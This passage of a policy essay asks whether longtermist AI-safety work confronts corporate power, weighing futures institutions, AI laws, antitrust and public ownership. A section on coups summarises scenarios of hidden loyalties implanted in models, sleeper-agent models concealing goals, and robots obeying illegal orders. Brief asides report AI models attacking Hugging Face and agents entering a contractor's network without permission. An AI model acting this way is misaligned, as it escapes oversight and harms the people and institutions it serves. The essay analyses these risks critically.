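Campaigners have made radical demands in the name of humanity as a whole. In a 1955 manifesto, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others said they spoke as "members of the species Man", warned about the hydrogen bomb and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. In the 1980s, American campaigners who warned of the end of civilisation also told the American and Soviet governments to stop making nuclear weapons. Speaking for everyone helped these movements attract people who agreed about little else, and they could still name the governments that had to change.

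Something similar may be possible with climate change. In *Geopolitan Democracy in the Anthropocene*, Eckersley sees democratic problems in plans for experts to manage the planet, but thinks the idea of humans as a geological force could help renew democracy. Swyngedouw showed how talk of catastrophe can narrow a debate, but he didn't show that it must.

The charge of depoliticization also seems odd for AI risk by 2026, when Trump and his allies were dismissing concern about it as alarmism and people in the AI industry were funding rival political groups. Critics can reply that parties may fight over AI without questioning who owns the technology. The two groups with industry money disagreed about how strictly to regulate private AI companies, not about whether private companies should build the technology. This reply is fair, but it makes the charge hard to disprove, because any dispute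 that stops short of attacking capitalism will seem to confirm it. The same problem arises with climate change, which Swyngedouw described as a matter of consensus in 2010, when American politicians were already fighting bitterly over it.

Luccioni and LaCroix call the campaign against data centres one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 American elections, and cite polls in which most Americans opposed building more of them. New York State has temporarily halted construction. People who disagree about Trump, and perhaps about extinction too, can unite against a particular company that wants their town's water and electricity. These campaigns suggest that a specific opponent can unite people at least as well as a common danger can.

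The existing studies of extinction headlines measured how much people worried about various harms, not what they wanted done. Researchers could get better evidence by showing one group a warning that AI threatens humanity and another group the same warning with the responsible companies named, then asking both whether they supported strict liability, public ownership or a pause. If support for these measures was lower in the group that saw no companies named, the critics would have evidence for their main claim.

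### Whether the fault lies in the framing

Warnings about the whole species often appear alongside complaints about particular people and institutions. The Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement, also has a page on AI risks that discusses malicious use and competitive races. It recommends holding developers liable for harm. The essay *Keep The Future Human* warns that governments or private interests could use AI to watch and control a population. In a speech on 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris listed threats to "humanity as a whole" together with threats to individuals, communities and the most vulnerable.

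Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, noted that Harris was applauded for mentioning current harms but objected that she still built her policy around "safe AI". A speaker can mention vulnerable people without saying who has power over them. The critics want the speaker to say who is causing the danger and who should pay to reduce it.

Bostrom's framing is itself at fault in treating humanity as a subject with its own point of view, because deaths that don't affect humanity's long-term prospects then become a small misstep. Naming some companies wouldn't correct that. But extinction would kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough for most people to fear it without adopting this point of view. Effective altruists have debated how to present the danger. In the discussion of *Long-termism vs existential risk*, a post on their forum, one commenter warned that an unfamiliar vision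 of the far future would alienate most living people.

Most of the problem with speaking of humanity as a single subject is what people leave out. The omission may be deliberate, since a short statement gets more signatures if it doesn't say who has to give something up. The Center for AI Safety could have added to its statement on extinction risk that companies should be liable for the harm their systems do. The statement would still have warned of a risk to the whole species, but the heads of the three leading AI companies might not have signed it.

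## Are AI governance and longtermist institutional reform systemic change?

Longtermists can reply that many of them work on changing institutions. They have designed new chambers of parliament and campaigned for laws on frontier AI companies. Some want a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development worldwide, and others study how the head of an AI company might seize control of a country. All of this is systemic change in the usual sense. A second chamber that could veto laws on behalf of people not yet born would be a bigger break with existing politics than much of what the left proposes for AI. On this view, the claim in premise 3 that longtermist work mostly leaves institutions unchanged is out of date.

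The reply that AI governance and longtermist reform are systemic change because they change institutions is a little too broad. A law requiring every chatbot to carry a warning label would also change an institution, but it would satisfy none of the critics. Whether a reform answers their objection depends on how deeply it changes the institution.

### Three levels of change

The shallowest reforms impose new rules on an AI company, such as a requirement to report accidents, but leave the same people owning and running it. Deeper reforms give decision-making power to someone who lacked it, so that a regulator or a group of citizens can stop a release that the chief executive wants. The deepest reforms change who owns the company or how it makes money, so that its managers no longer benefit from rushing releases.

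These levels overlap, because a large enough fine for breaking a rule also changes incentives. It makes sense to classify a measure by the deepest level at which it would make a noticeable difference, so a token fine doesn't count as a change in incentives.

Deeper changes aren't always more effective. Governments used rules and taxes to get lead out of petrol without changing who owned the oil companies. That worked partly because the companies could sell unleaded petrol instead. Critics of AI companies doubt that rules will work as well when the dangerous product is also the most profitable one.

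### Four institutions for future generations

In their 2021 chapter *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosopher Tyler John and MacAskill say that elected politicians usually look two to five years ahead. Politicians neglect the future partly because they know little about it and partly because they care more about people alive now. But institutions would push even a well-informed, well-meaning politician to neglect it. Voters can see how the economy did last year but not how it will do in twenty years, so a politician who wants to win the next election delivers benefits that voters will notice and puts off the costs.

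John and MacAskill want governments to set up their own research institutes to correct politicians' ignorance. The institutes would choose their own topics and publish regular reports on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Professional associations might pick the researchers instead of politicians. A strong version of the proposal could require the legislature to read the reports and reply.

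The United States once had such a body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. A 1990 study found that 91 per cent of congressional staff considered its reports useful or very useful, and according to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped to save about $60 billion. Congress abolished it anyway. An institute like this counts as a change at the level of rules only if the legislature has to respond to it, and even then politicians still make every decision.

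Futures assemblies address the incentives that come with elections. Each would be a permanent body of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and paid about as much as legislators, who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years, set their own agenda and consult experts. They would not need campaign money or a party's approval, and an industry would have little time to win them over.

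Ireland set up a citizens' assembly in 2016, and its deliberations led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly had no power to change the constitution, and a futures assembly's advice wouldn't be binding either. John and MacAskill expect that a government would risk some damage to its reputation by ignoring the advice. This would shift decision-making power only slightly, because ordinary citizens would gain a public platform but no veto.

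A posterity impact assessment would work like the environmental assessments many countries require before road construction. Legislators who proposed a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to publish a forecast of those effects. A bill Lord Bird introduced in the British House of Lords would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead and explain how they would reduce any harm. John and MacAskill would go further and give a harm two centuries away the same weight as one next year.

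In a mild version of the scheme, embarrassment would be the only penalty for proposing a harmful law. In a tougher version, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the damage they expected. This would change incentives, though for legislators rather than companies, whereas the mild version is a rule. Both versions would give a lot of influence to whoever wrote the forecasts. For example, before subsidising a data centre, a government might have to estimate what the models trained there could do by 2050, and many of the people best able to judge that are employed by AI companies.

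The most ambitious proposal is a legislative chamber for future generations. The lower house would look after people alive now, the upper house would look after everyone who comes later, and a bill would need the approval of both. A lottery would select the upper house, with some places for experts. Its members would pursue long-term targets set with an independent research institute, and their pensions would depend on results decades later. In one version, the members sitting at that later time would decide what pensions their predecessors deserved, knowing that a later house would judge them too.

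Such a chamber would redistribute decision-making power, but John and MacAskill call it speculative and say it needs a more long-term culture than any modern nation has. Hungary and Israel each created a commissioner for future generations with strong powers, and neither arrangement lasted more than about five years. John and MacAskill conclude that bodies with a veto are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. They would start with milder reforms and build up over decades or centuries, which is far too slow for a danger that might arrive within ten years. Congress also abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had no veto, so milder bodies aren't safe either.

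None of the four institutions acts on companies directly. John and MacAskill list politicians' economic dependence on firms among the causes of short-termism, a criticism Srinivasan might also make, but they object to this dependence only where the firms have short horizons. Their objection would not apply to an AI company that paid for half the country's election campaigns if its leaders planned centuries ahead.

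Acting for future people can also harm poor people now. Freiman discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that a fully longtermist economic policy might move money from today's poor to today's rich, because entrepreneurs would use it to produce growth that benefits later generations. Cowen doesn't endorse the policy, and Freiman considers it politically infeasible. A chamber whose members never faced an election might be more willing to consider it. Adopting the policy would also be systemic change, but in the opposite direction from the one Crary and Srinivasan had in mind.

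### Laws, promises and a pause

AI governance deals with the companies more directly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.006 per cent of that revenue, which hardly changes its incentives. The Act belongs at the level of rules. The company still decides what to train and when to release it, but outsiders learn more about what went wrong.

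California's SB 813 is harder to classify. As State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but if a certified model injured somebody, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. The certifiers would have gained some power to decide what counted as safe enough. But the bill would also have weakened the incentive that fear of lawsuits already gives developers, and certifiers who wanted business would have had a reason to please the industry.

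The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, test the models, order changes and, if necessary, take a model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's maximum for a single violation.

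The European law operates at the level of decision-making power because it lets a public body overrule a company and withdraw its model. The law has less power over a model that a company trains and uses only in America. This limit matters because one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing internally.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A law with the same content would be a substantial set of rules, but the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it doesn't reach even the level of rules. Anthropic's promise to pause training was also voluntary, and the company withdrew it.

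An enforced international pause would change much more. Governments would agree to ban training models above some limit, and would check one another's compliance by tracking the advanced chips that such training needs. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement along these lines. It would move the decision about whether to build the most capable systems from a few companies to governments. It would also change incentives while it lasted, since a company whose rivals had stopped would have less reason to hurry. Ownership would stay the same, and the companies that led when the pause began would probably still lead when it ended.

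The table places each measure on the scale and shows how much freedom it would leave an AI company.

| Measure | Deepest level reached | What an AI company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Research institute in government | Rules, if legislators must reply | Carry on as before |
| Futures assembly | Decision-making power, weakly | Carry on unless the government takes the advice |
| Posterity impact assessment | Rules; incentives for legislators in the tough version | Carry on, though laws that favour it would need a published forecast |
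| Chamber for future generations | Decision-making power | Whatever both chambers allow |
| RAISE Act | Rules | Release what it likes, if it publishes plans and reports incidents |
| SB 813, as introduced | Decision-making power, weakly | Do without a certificate |
| EU enforcement powers | Decision-making power | Sell a withdrawn model outside Europe |
| White House accord | None | Break its promise |
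| Enforced international pause | Decision-making power, and incentives while it lasts | Sell the models it already has |

### Guarding against a coup

Some recent longtermist work is about concentrated power itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a small group take over an established democracy. They would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials if obedient AI systems did those jobs.

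This could happen openly. An army in a hurry might replace its soldiers with robots whose makers trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, some of the robots may obey an illegal order.

It could also happen in secret. The head of an AI company might replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and have them build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and eventually the army would buy systems that answered to him. Or a few insiders might keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to design weapons or hack into military systems. Forethought says all of this would take AI far more capable than any that existed when it wrote. But researchers had already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they have a chance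 to act on them.

Alignment research alone wouldn't remove this danger, so Forethought's remedies are political as well as technical. It wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties. It also wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. Contracts between governments and AI companies could let each side veto especially dangerous projects. Forethought also advises against merging AI development into one national project unless other risks make this necessary, because a project without competitors would have less reason to share its best models.

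Several of these measures redistribute decision-making power and treat the heads of AI companies as possible wrongdoers, so it would be hard to call them a technical fix that ignores who runs the companies. However, none of the measures changes who owns the companies.

Sharing power among more people also creates risks. The forum post *mythos and ai enabled coups* expects other developers, and eventually open models, to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It argues that a smaller group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. To limit this risk, Forethought proposes giving powerful hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and monitoring how they use them. It would share strategic advice much more widely.

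80,000 Hours has taken up the same concern. Its website lists extreme power concentration second among its core problems, after AI systems that seek power, and lists gradual disempowerment as an emerging priority. Its profile *Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar (2025), begins with present inequality. The three richest men in the world together own around $1 trillion, while more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. The profile calls this "a problem in its own right" but adds that power is still fairly widely spread, since no company earns even 1 per cent of the world's income. It is about a future in which a tiny group makes every important decision.

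Critics can answer that preventing that future could leave today's concentration of power exactly as it is. The profile bases its optimism on the claim that nearly everyone would benefit from preventing extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now, because a rival might otherwise overtake them. That gives a billionaire a reason to support a rule that stops another billionaire from becoming a dictator, but not a rule that reduces his own power.

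Present concentration of power may also lead to the future kind. To illustrate the danger, 80,000 Hours imagines a company called Apex AI that automates AI research in 2029, slightly ahead of its competitors. When the government merges American AI development into one project, Apex uses its lead to win three of the nine seats on the governing council and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 the president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict disaster if he does, and he drops the idea.

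In this story, Apex is already too powerful before anyone seizes power. Most of the measures in the profile, such as audits, transparency and protection for whistleblowers, would expose what Apex was doing without making it smaller. Giving more people access to the best models and building data centres in other democracies would do more to reduce its lead. The measures don't include a ban on building such systems or a change in who owns them.

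So far this is also a very small part of longtermist work. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the risk, many of them part-time. In September 2025 it knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million. It advises most people to bear the problem in mind rather than work on it directly. It also recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", because loud warnings could give ambitious people ideas or set off a scramble for power. That worry is reasonable when applied to publishing detailed plans for a coup, but the advice about language will strengthen the suspicion that longtermists want to avoid confronting anyone in particular.

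### Who designs the reforms

A reform can change who decides without giving most people any part in the decision. Cremer and Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, make this criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They quote Ord's hope that once humanity reaches safety, "we will have time to think", and ask who "we" is. Someone who hopes to overcome the limits of human biology sees slower technological progress as a danger, while someone who fears what the technology will do sees it as a relief. Cremer and Kemp argue that choosing which risks to accept requires collective deliberation as well as expertise. In a 2024 version of the argument, they add that the field's dominant approach doesn't represent most people's values and suits elites who contribute to the danger.

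Cremer and Kemp take Ord's book *The Precipice* as an example. It ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet recommends research into aligned human-level AI instead of delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. They note that people in the same field are often willing to ban dangerous experiments on viruses. They suspect this difference depends more on what longtermists want than on what is feasible, since many longtermists hope for a future that includes advanced AI but not engineered viruses.

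Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of technological determinism, the belief that a technology will arrive whatever anyone decides. If that were true, the only choice left would be to build the safe version first. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned its hostile use and seems to have curtailed further research. But no large industry was making money from weather weapons, so governments gave up much less than they would by halting AI.

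The complaint that longtermists won't consider stopping is now out of date. Since 2021, people worried about extinction have called for a pause in public letters, drafted a treaty to enforce one and, in Amodei's case, argued for a slowdown while running a frontier AI company. The question about who decides is still a fair one, because company executives and heads of government negotiate the accords, and specialists draft the treaties.

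An enforced pause on AI development raises the concern about government power most sharply. Cremer and Kemp warn that fear of extinction is an ideal excuse for emergency powers, which governments tend to keep. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions came to support a vast surveillance system. Because of the threat of sudden nuclear war, the president alone can decide to launch American missiles. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the disaster.

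The global surveillance that Bostrom has discussed, in which every citizen might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, would shift power on a huge scale. That would be systemic change, but critics on the left would not accept it as an answer to the objection.

Inspectors could monitor a pause on AI by watching the companies without watching everybody else, because the largest training runs take place in enormous data centres. But someone would still have to set the limit and decide when to lift it, and the public would have trouble checking their reasons if governments kept the evidence secret.

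John and MacAskill's proposals are more democratic than the charge of expert rule suggests. Experts designed the futures assembly, but ordinary citizens would sit in it and choose what to discuss. The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, makes a democratic case for such reforms, arguing that future people have a very large stake in present decisions but no representation in them. The chamber for future generations is more troubling, because its unelected members could block laws passed by elected representatives.

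### How much of premise 3 remains

Premise 3 was about right on where the money goes, but its further claim that the work leaves institutions unchanged is false as it stands. Longtermists and people in AI safety work on new rules for AI companies, and some of their proposals would let a government overrule a company's decision to build or release a model. If a law like the RAISE Act would have passed without them, they deserve less credit for it, but that would not make premise 3 true, because the premise is about the kind of work they choose.

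A narrower version of the objection survives, which is that this work often seeks to change the rules and sometimes who can stop a company, but seldom who owns it or what it earns money from. Experts and officials also do most of the designing. The main exception is futures assemblies, which have been proposed but not set up. This criticism is serious if the danger comes mainly from what the owners want and what the market rewards. If the danger comes mainly from the lack of anyone able to make a company stop, longtermists are already working at the right level, though with a small share of their money.

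## Antitrust as a way to govern AI

Premise 5 of the systemic change objection is that feasible work confronting corporate and political power would reduce the danger from AI more than longtermists' current work does. Antitrust is the most readily available candidate because governments already have the laws and the staff to enforce them. They can block mergers that would create too much market power, punish a dominant company for shutting out its rivals, and prosecute competitors that collude. Antitrust can also change who owns a company, which longtermist proposals seldom do.

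### Where market power sits

The AI supply chain has four main layers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. Frontier AI companies use it to train models. Other businesses build applications on top of those models, such as a program that summarises contracts for lawyers.

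There is much less competition in the lower layers of the AI industry, such as chips, than in applications, where almost any programmer can start a business. Nvidia has more than half of the market for the graphics processors in AI data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Programmers have also written years' worth of code with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and moving to another company's chips can mean rewriting it. Kirkwood's *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (2025) reports that the French competition authority is worried about this dependence. The United States, Britain, the EU, South Korea and China have opened inquiries into Nvidia too.

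Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find concentration within and across layers. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models and puts them in its search engine. Britain's competition authority found over 90 partnerships and investments connecting Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that companies that control chips or computing power might withhold them from competitors.

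Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that such concentration can discourage investment and innovation, harm users and threaten national security. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* adds surveillance, manipulation and lost jobs to the list of harms. These are good reasons to enforce antitrust law, but to support premise 5, critics also have to show that spreading power among more companies would make a catastrophe less likely.

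### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

In a natural monopoly, one company can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. Water is the usual example, since a second water company would have to lay a second set of pipes. *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly* summarises an interview in which Narechania argues that AI may be becoming a natural monopoly too. As models become more expensive to develop, fewer companies can compete, until perhaps only one or a few remain.

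Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model costs $10 billion and serving each customer costs $50 a year. A monopolist with 200 million customers spends $100 per customer in the first year. If four companies train their own models and split those customers equally, each spends $250 per customer, so the monopolist can undercut them all.

But copying an existing model may cost much less. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how the small Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat its American rivals with a fraction of their resources. If a follower can train a nearly equal model for $1 billion, it can serve 50 million customers at $70 each, which is less than the monopolist's $100. Customers who need the best model would still pay the leader. Several companies still compete at the frontier, which is some evidence that training models isn't a natural monopoly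 yet.

If it isn't, a court could split an AI company without making AI much more expensive. But rivals would keep appearing even if regulators did nothing, so nobody could count on one company winning the race and ending it.

### Five tools

In *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, von Thun and Hanley (2024) offer a roadmap for using competition policy to keep AI open. Governments have five main tools for this.

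Merger control stops a purchase before it happens. Nvidia gave up on buying the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal antitrust agencies, sued to block the deal. Merger control does nothing about a company that becomes dominant without buying other companies.

Separation rules bar a company from owning businesses in two layers. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway with its own coal mines could overcharge rival mines for transport. A cloud company that trains models has a similar incentive to overcharge rival developers for computing power. Under a strict separation rule, Google would have to choose between renting out computing power and training Gemini.

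A non-discrimination duty requires a company to treat all its customers alike, without changing ownership. A cloud company would have to offer a rival developer the same prices and waiting times it gives its own researchers. Enforcing this would be hard when chips are scarce, because a regulator would have to check who got them first.

Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to leave a company. For instance, phone companies have to let departing customers keep their numbers. In AI, a rule might require Nvidia to let CUDA programs run on other companies' chips.

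A break-up divides an existing company. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, but the company did not give up its local telephone networks until 1984, when they became seven regional companies. The government sued Google over online search in 2020, and in 2025 a judge refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser.

### Amazon and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may invest another $20 billion, while Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to KSL's *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon is expected to hold 14.7 per cent of the company and Google 13.7 per cent after the November listing. At the listing price of $83, those stakes would be worth roughly $160 billion and $150 billion.

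Amazon would own 23.8 per cent if it converted all its notes into shares, but it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO: Alphabet Set To Become Largest Shareholder* put the cap at 12 per cent in October. Either the terms have since changed or the percentages measure different things.

Merger control fits these stakes badly because it mainly covers purchases that bring control or influence. Neither company's shares carry votes, and Amazon has no board seat. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that neither partnership qualified for a merger investigation. The FTC (2025) published a staff report on cloud companies' AI partnerships, but no American case against either stake seems to have followed. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped a proposal in the search case to make Google sell its AI investments.

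Amazon and Google have more influence over Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders. Their cloud platforms handled 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Both companies also provide Anthropic's computing power and sell competing models. Anthropic warned investors that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing power.

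The contracts may matter more for safety than the shares do. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. If it pays in equal instalments, a six-month pause in its use of Amazon's cloud would still cost it about $5.5 billion. Antitrust law can sometimes limit long contracts that lock in a customer. A right to cancel for safety reasons would also make a pause cheaper.

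Forcing Amazon and Google to sell their shares in Anthropic would probably change less. Other investors could buy the shares on the stock market, and Anthropic would still depend on the same data centres.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts more than three million AI models and has 18 million users. The worry is that Nvidia could use the platform to favour its own chips, even though the deal wouldn't remove a direct rival, since Hugging Face doesn't make chips.

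Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that developers won't need Nvidia's chips to use Hugging Face. But The Indian Express notes that Nvidia could still make models there run fastest on its own hardware. Rival chip designers also use Hugging Face to test their products, and may not want to rely on a platform that Nvidia owns.

The Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department has also been investigating Nvidia more broadly since the Biden administration, including whether it offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment. *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* (2026) still listed the Hugging Face review on 24 November. Nvidia expects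 to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

The government could sue to block the deal or accept it on condition that Nvidia treats all chipmakers alike. Either remedy might protect competition but would not stop AI agents from breaking into Hugging Face again. The deal could also affect safety because the platform's owner can remove dangerous models, and Nvidia might hesitate to remove a popular one that helped it sell chips.

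### More rivals and a faster race

Breaking up a frontier AI company could make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system over the next decade, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. With six, it is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent.

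The 5 per cent might also rise, because each company would have more rivals that could overtake it while it tested a model. In July 2026 the leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. This supports premise 2, though companies that hope for permission to coordinate have a reason to emphasise the pressure.

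On the other hand, splitting a company would also split its chips and staff, so each part might advance more slowly. If a single developer dominated, one faulty training method could affect every frontier model, and the head of the company would be better placed to seize power.

More developers would also make it harder to tell who was responsible for an accident. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that consults agents from several companies about a slow internet connection. The agents end up using a defence contractor's network without permission, and nobody can tell which one was responsible. The paper proposes a new kind of corporation that AI agents would run but identifiable people would own, so that investigators could trace each action to an owner. This would make a market with many developers easier to police, but it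 wouldn't slow the race.

### Agreements to slow down

Companies could relieve the pressure by slowing down together, as Amodei proposed in September. But section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation.

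Four people who pay for AI services made that argument in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they want an injunction and triple damages. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from the government. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day a colleague of his confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks.

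The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The companies could answer that agreeing with a rival's essay isn't the same as making a pact.

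The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and said that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Regulators have reason to be suspicious of such claims. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of delaying pollution-control technology through a programme for sharing it.

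### Exemptions and public supervision

Congress could exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law. Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July that would exempt sharing information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

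Antitrust officials from both parties are sceptical of an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse.

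Kanter's answer works for some kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could probably warn Anthropic about a flaw in its test environments. But Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such agreements needed special protection.

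A company can also describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. A favourable answer wouldn't stop subscribers from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages that some joint ventures face, but Holland & Knight consider this only partial protection.

A compulsory slowdown would avoid most of these problems, because companies that obey a law aren't colluding. For example, the government can make all drug companies run trials before they release new medicines, even though the companies can't agree among themselves to delay them. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the plaintiffs don't object to AI companies asking the government for regulation. If Congress preferred talks between companies, it could authorise them, have officials attend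 and require a public record. The main obstacle is political, since President Trump calls the danger a hoax.

### Acting on chips and cloud computing

Regulators could also control the infrastructure without creating more frontier developers. They could require cloud companies to offer equal terms to every developer that meets safety standards and to refuse computing power to the rest. Inspectors could monitor this more easily if there were few suppliers, but antitrust enforcers usually want more. If Nvidia had to make CUDA work on rival chips, for example, computing would probably become cheaper, and more companies could afford to train dangerous models.

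The table gives the likely effects of each measure on the race.

| Measure | Number of frontier developers | Speed of the race |
|---|---|---|
| Block Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face | Same | Little change |
| Make Amazon and Google sell their Anthropic shares | Same | Little change |
| Give all developers equal access to cloud computing | Probably more | Faster |
| Give equal access only to developers that meet safety standards | Perhaps more | Depends on how strict the standards are |
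| Make CUDA work on rival chips | Probably more | Faster |
| Split a frontier company | More | Probably faster, though each part has fewer chips |
| Let AI companies cancel computing contracts for safety reasons | Same | Perhaps slower |

Antitrust gives premise 5 some support if the main danger is that a few companies become too powerful. It offers much less to someone who mainly fears that humans will lose control of AI, because the measures that would weaken the companies most could also speed up the race to build more capable AI. That person would do better to campaign for a compulsory wait before companies train or release more capable models, which many people in AI governance already want.

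## Public ownership of AI companies

Public ownership seems to support premise 5, the case for confronting corporate power, more strongly than antitrust does. A public owner could tell a frontier AI company to wait, whereas breaking up the company might only give it more rivals to race. But some forms of public ownership would earn the public money without giving it any say over what the companies build.

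### Four kinds of public ownership

With a passive stake, the government collects dividends and gains if the share price rises, but leaves decisions to the company. The Trump administration's 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which it took in 2025, works roughly like this. A voting stake also lets the government help to choose directors and block some decisions. Under full nationalisation, the government owns the whole company and appoints its managers, as Britain did with its coal mines in 1947. The fourth option is a public AI system, where the government leaves existing companies in private hands and builds its own model, which people can use instead of ChatGPT or Claude.

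Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is none of these, despite its name, because Anthropic owns it.

### How the Sanders bill would work

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have a voting stake in big AI companies. In a New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he wrote that AI smarter than humans might act independently, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund.

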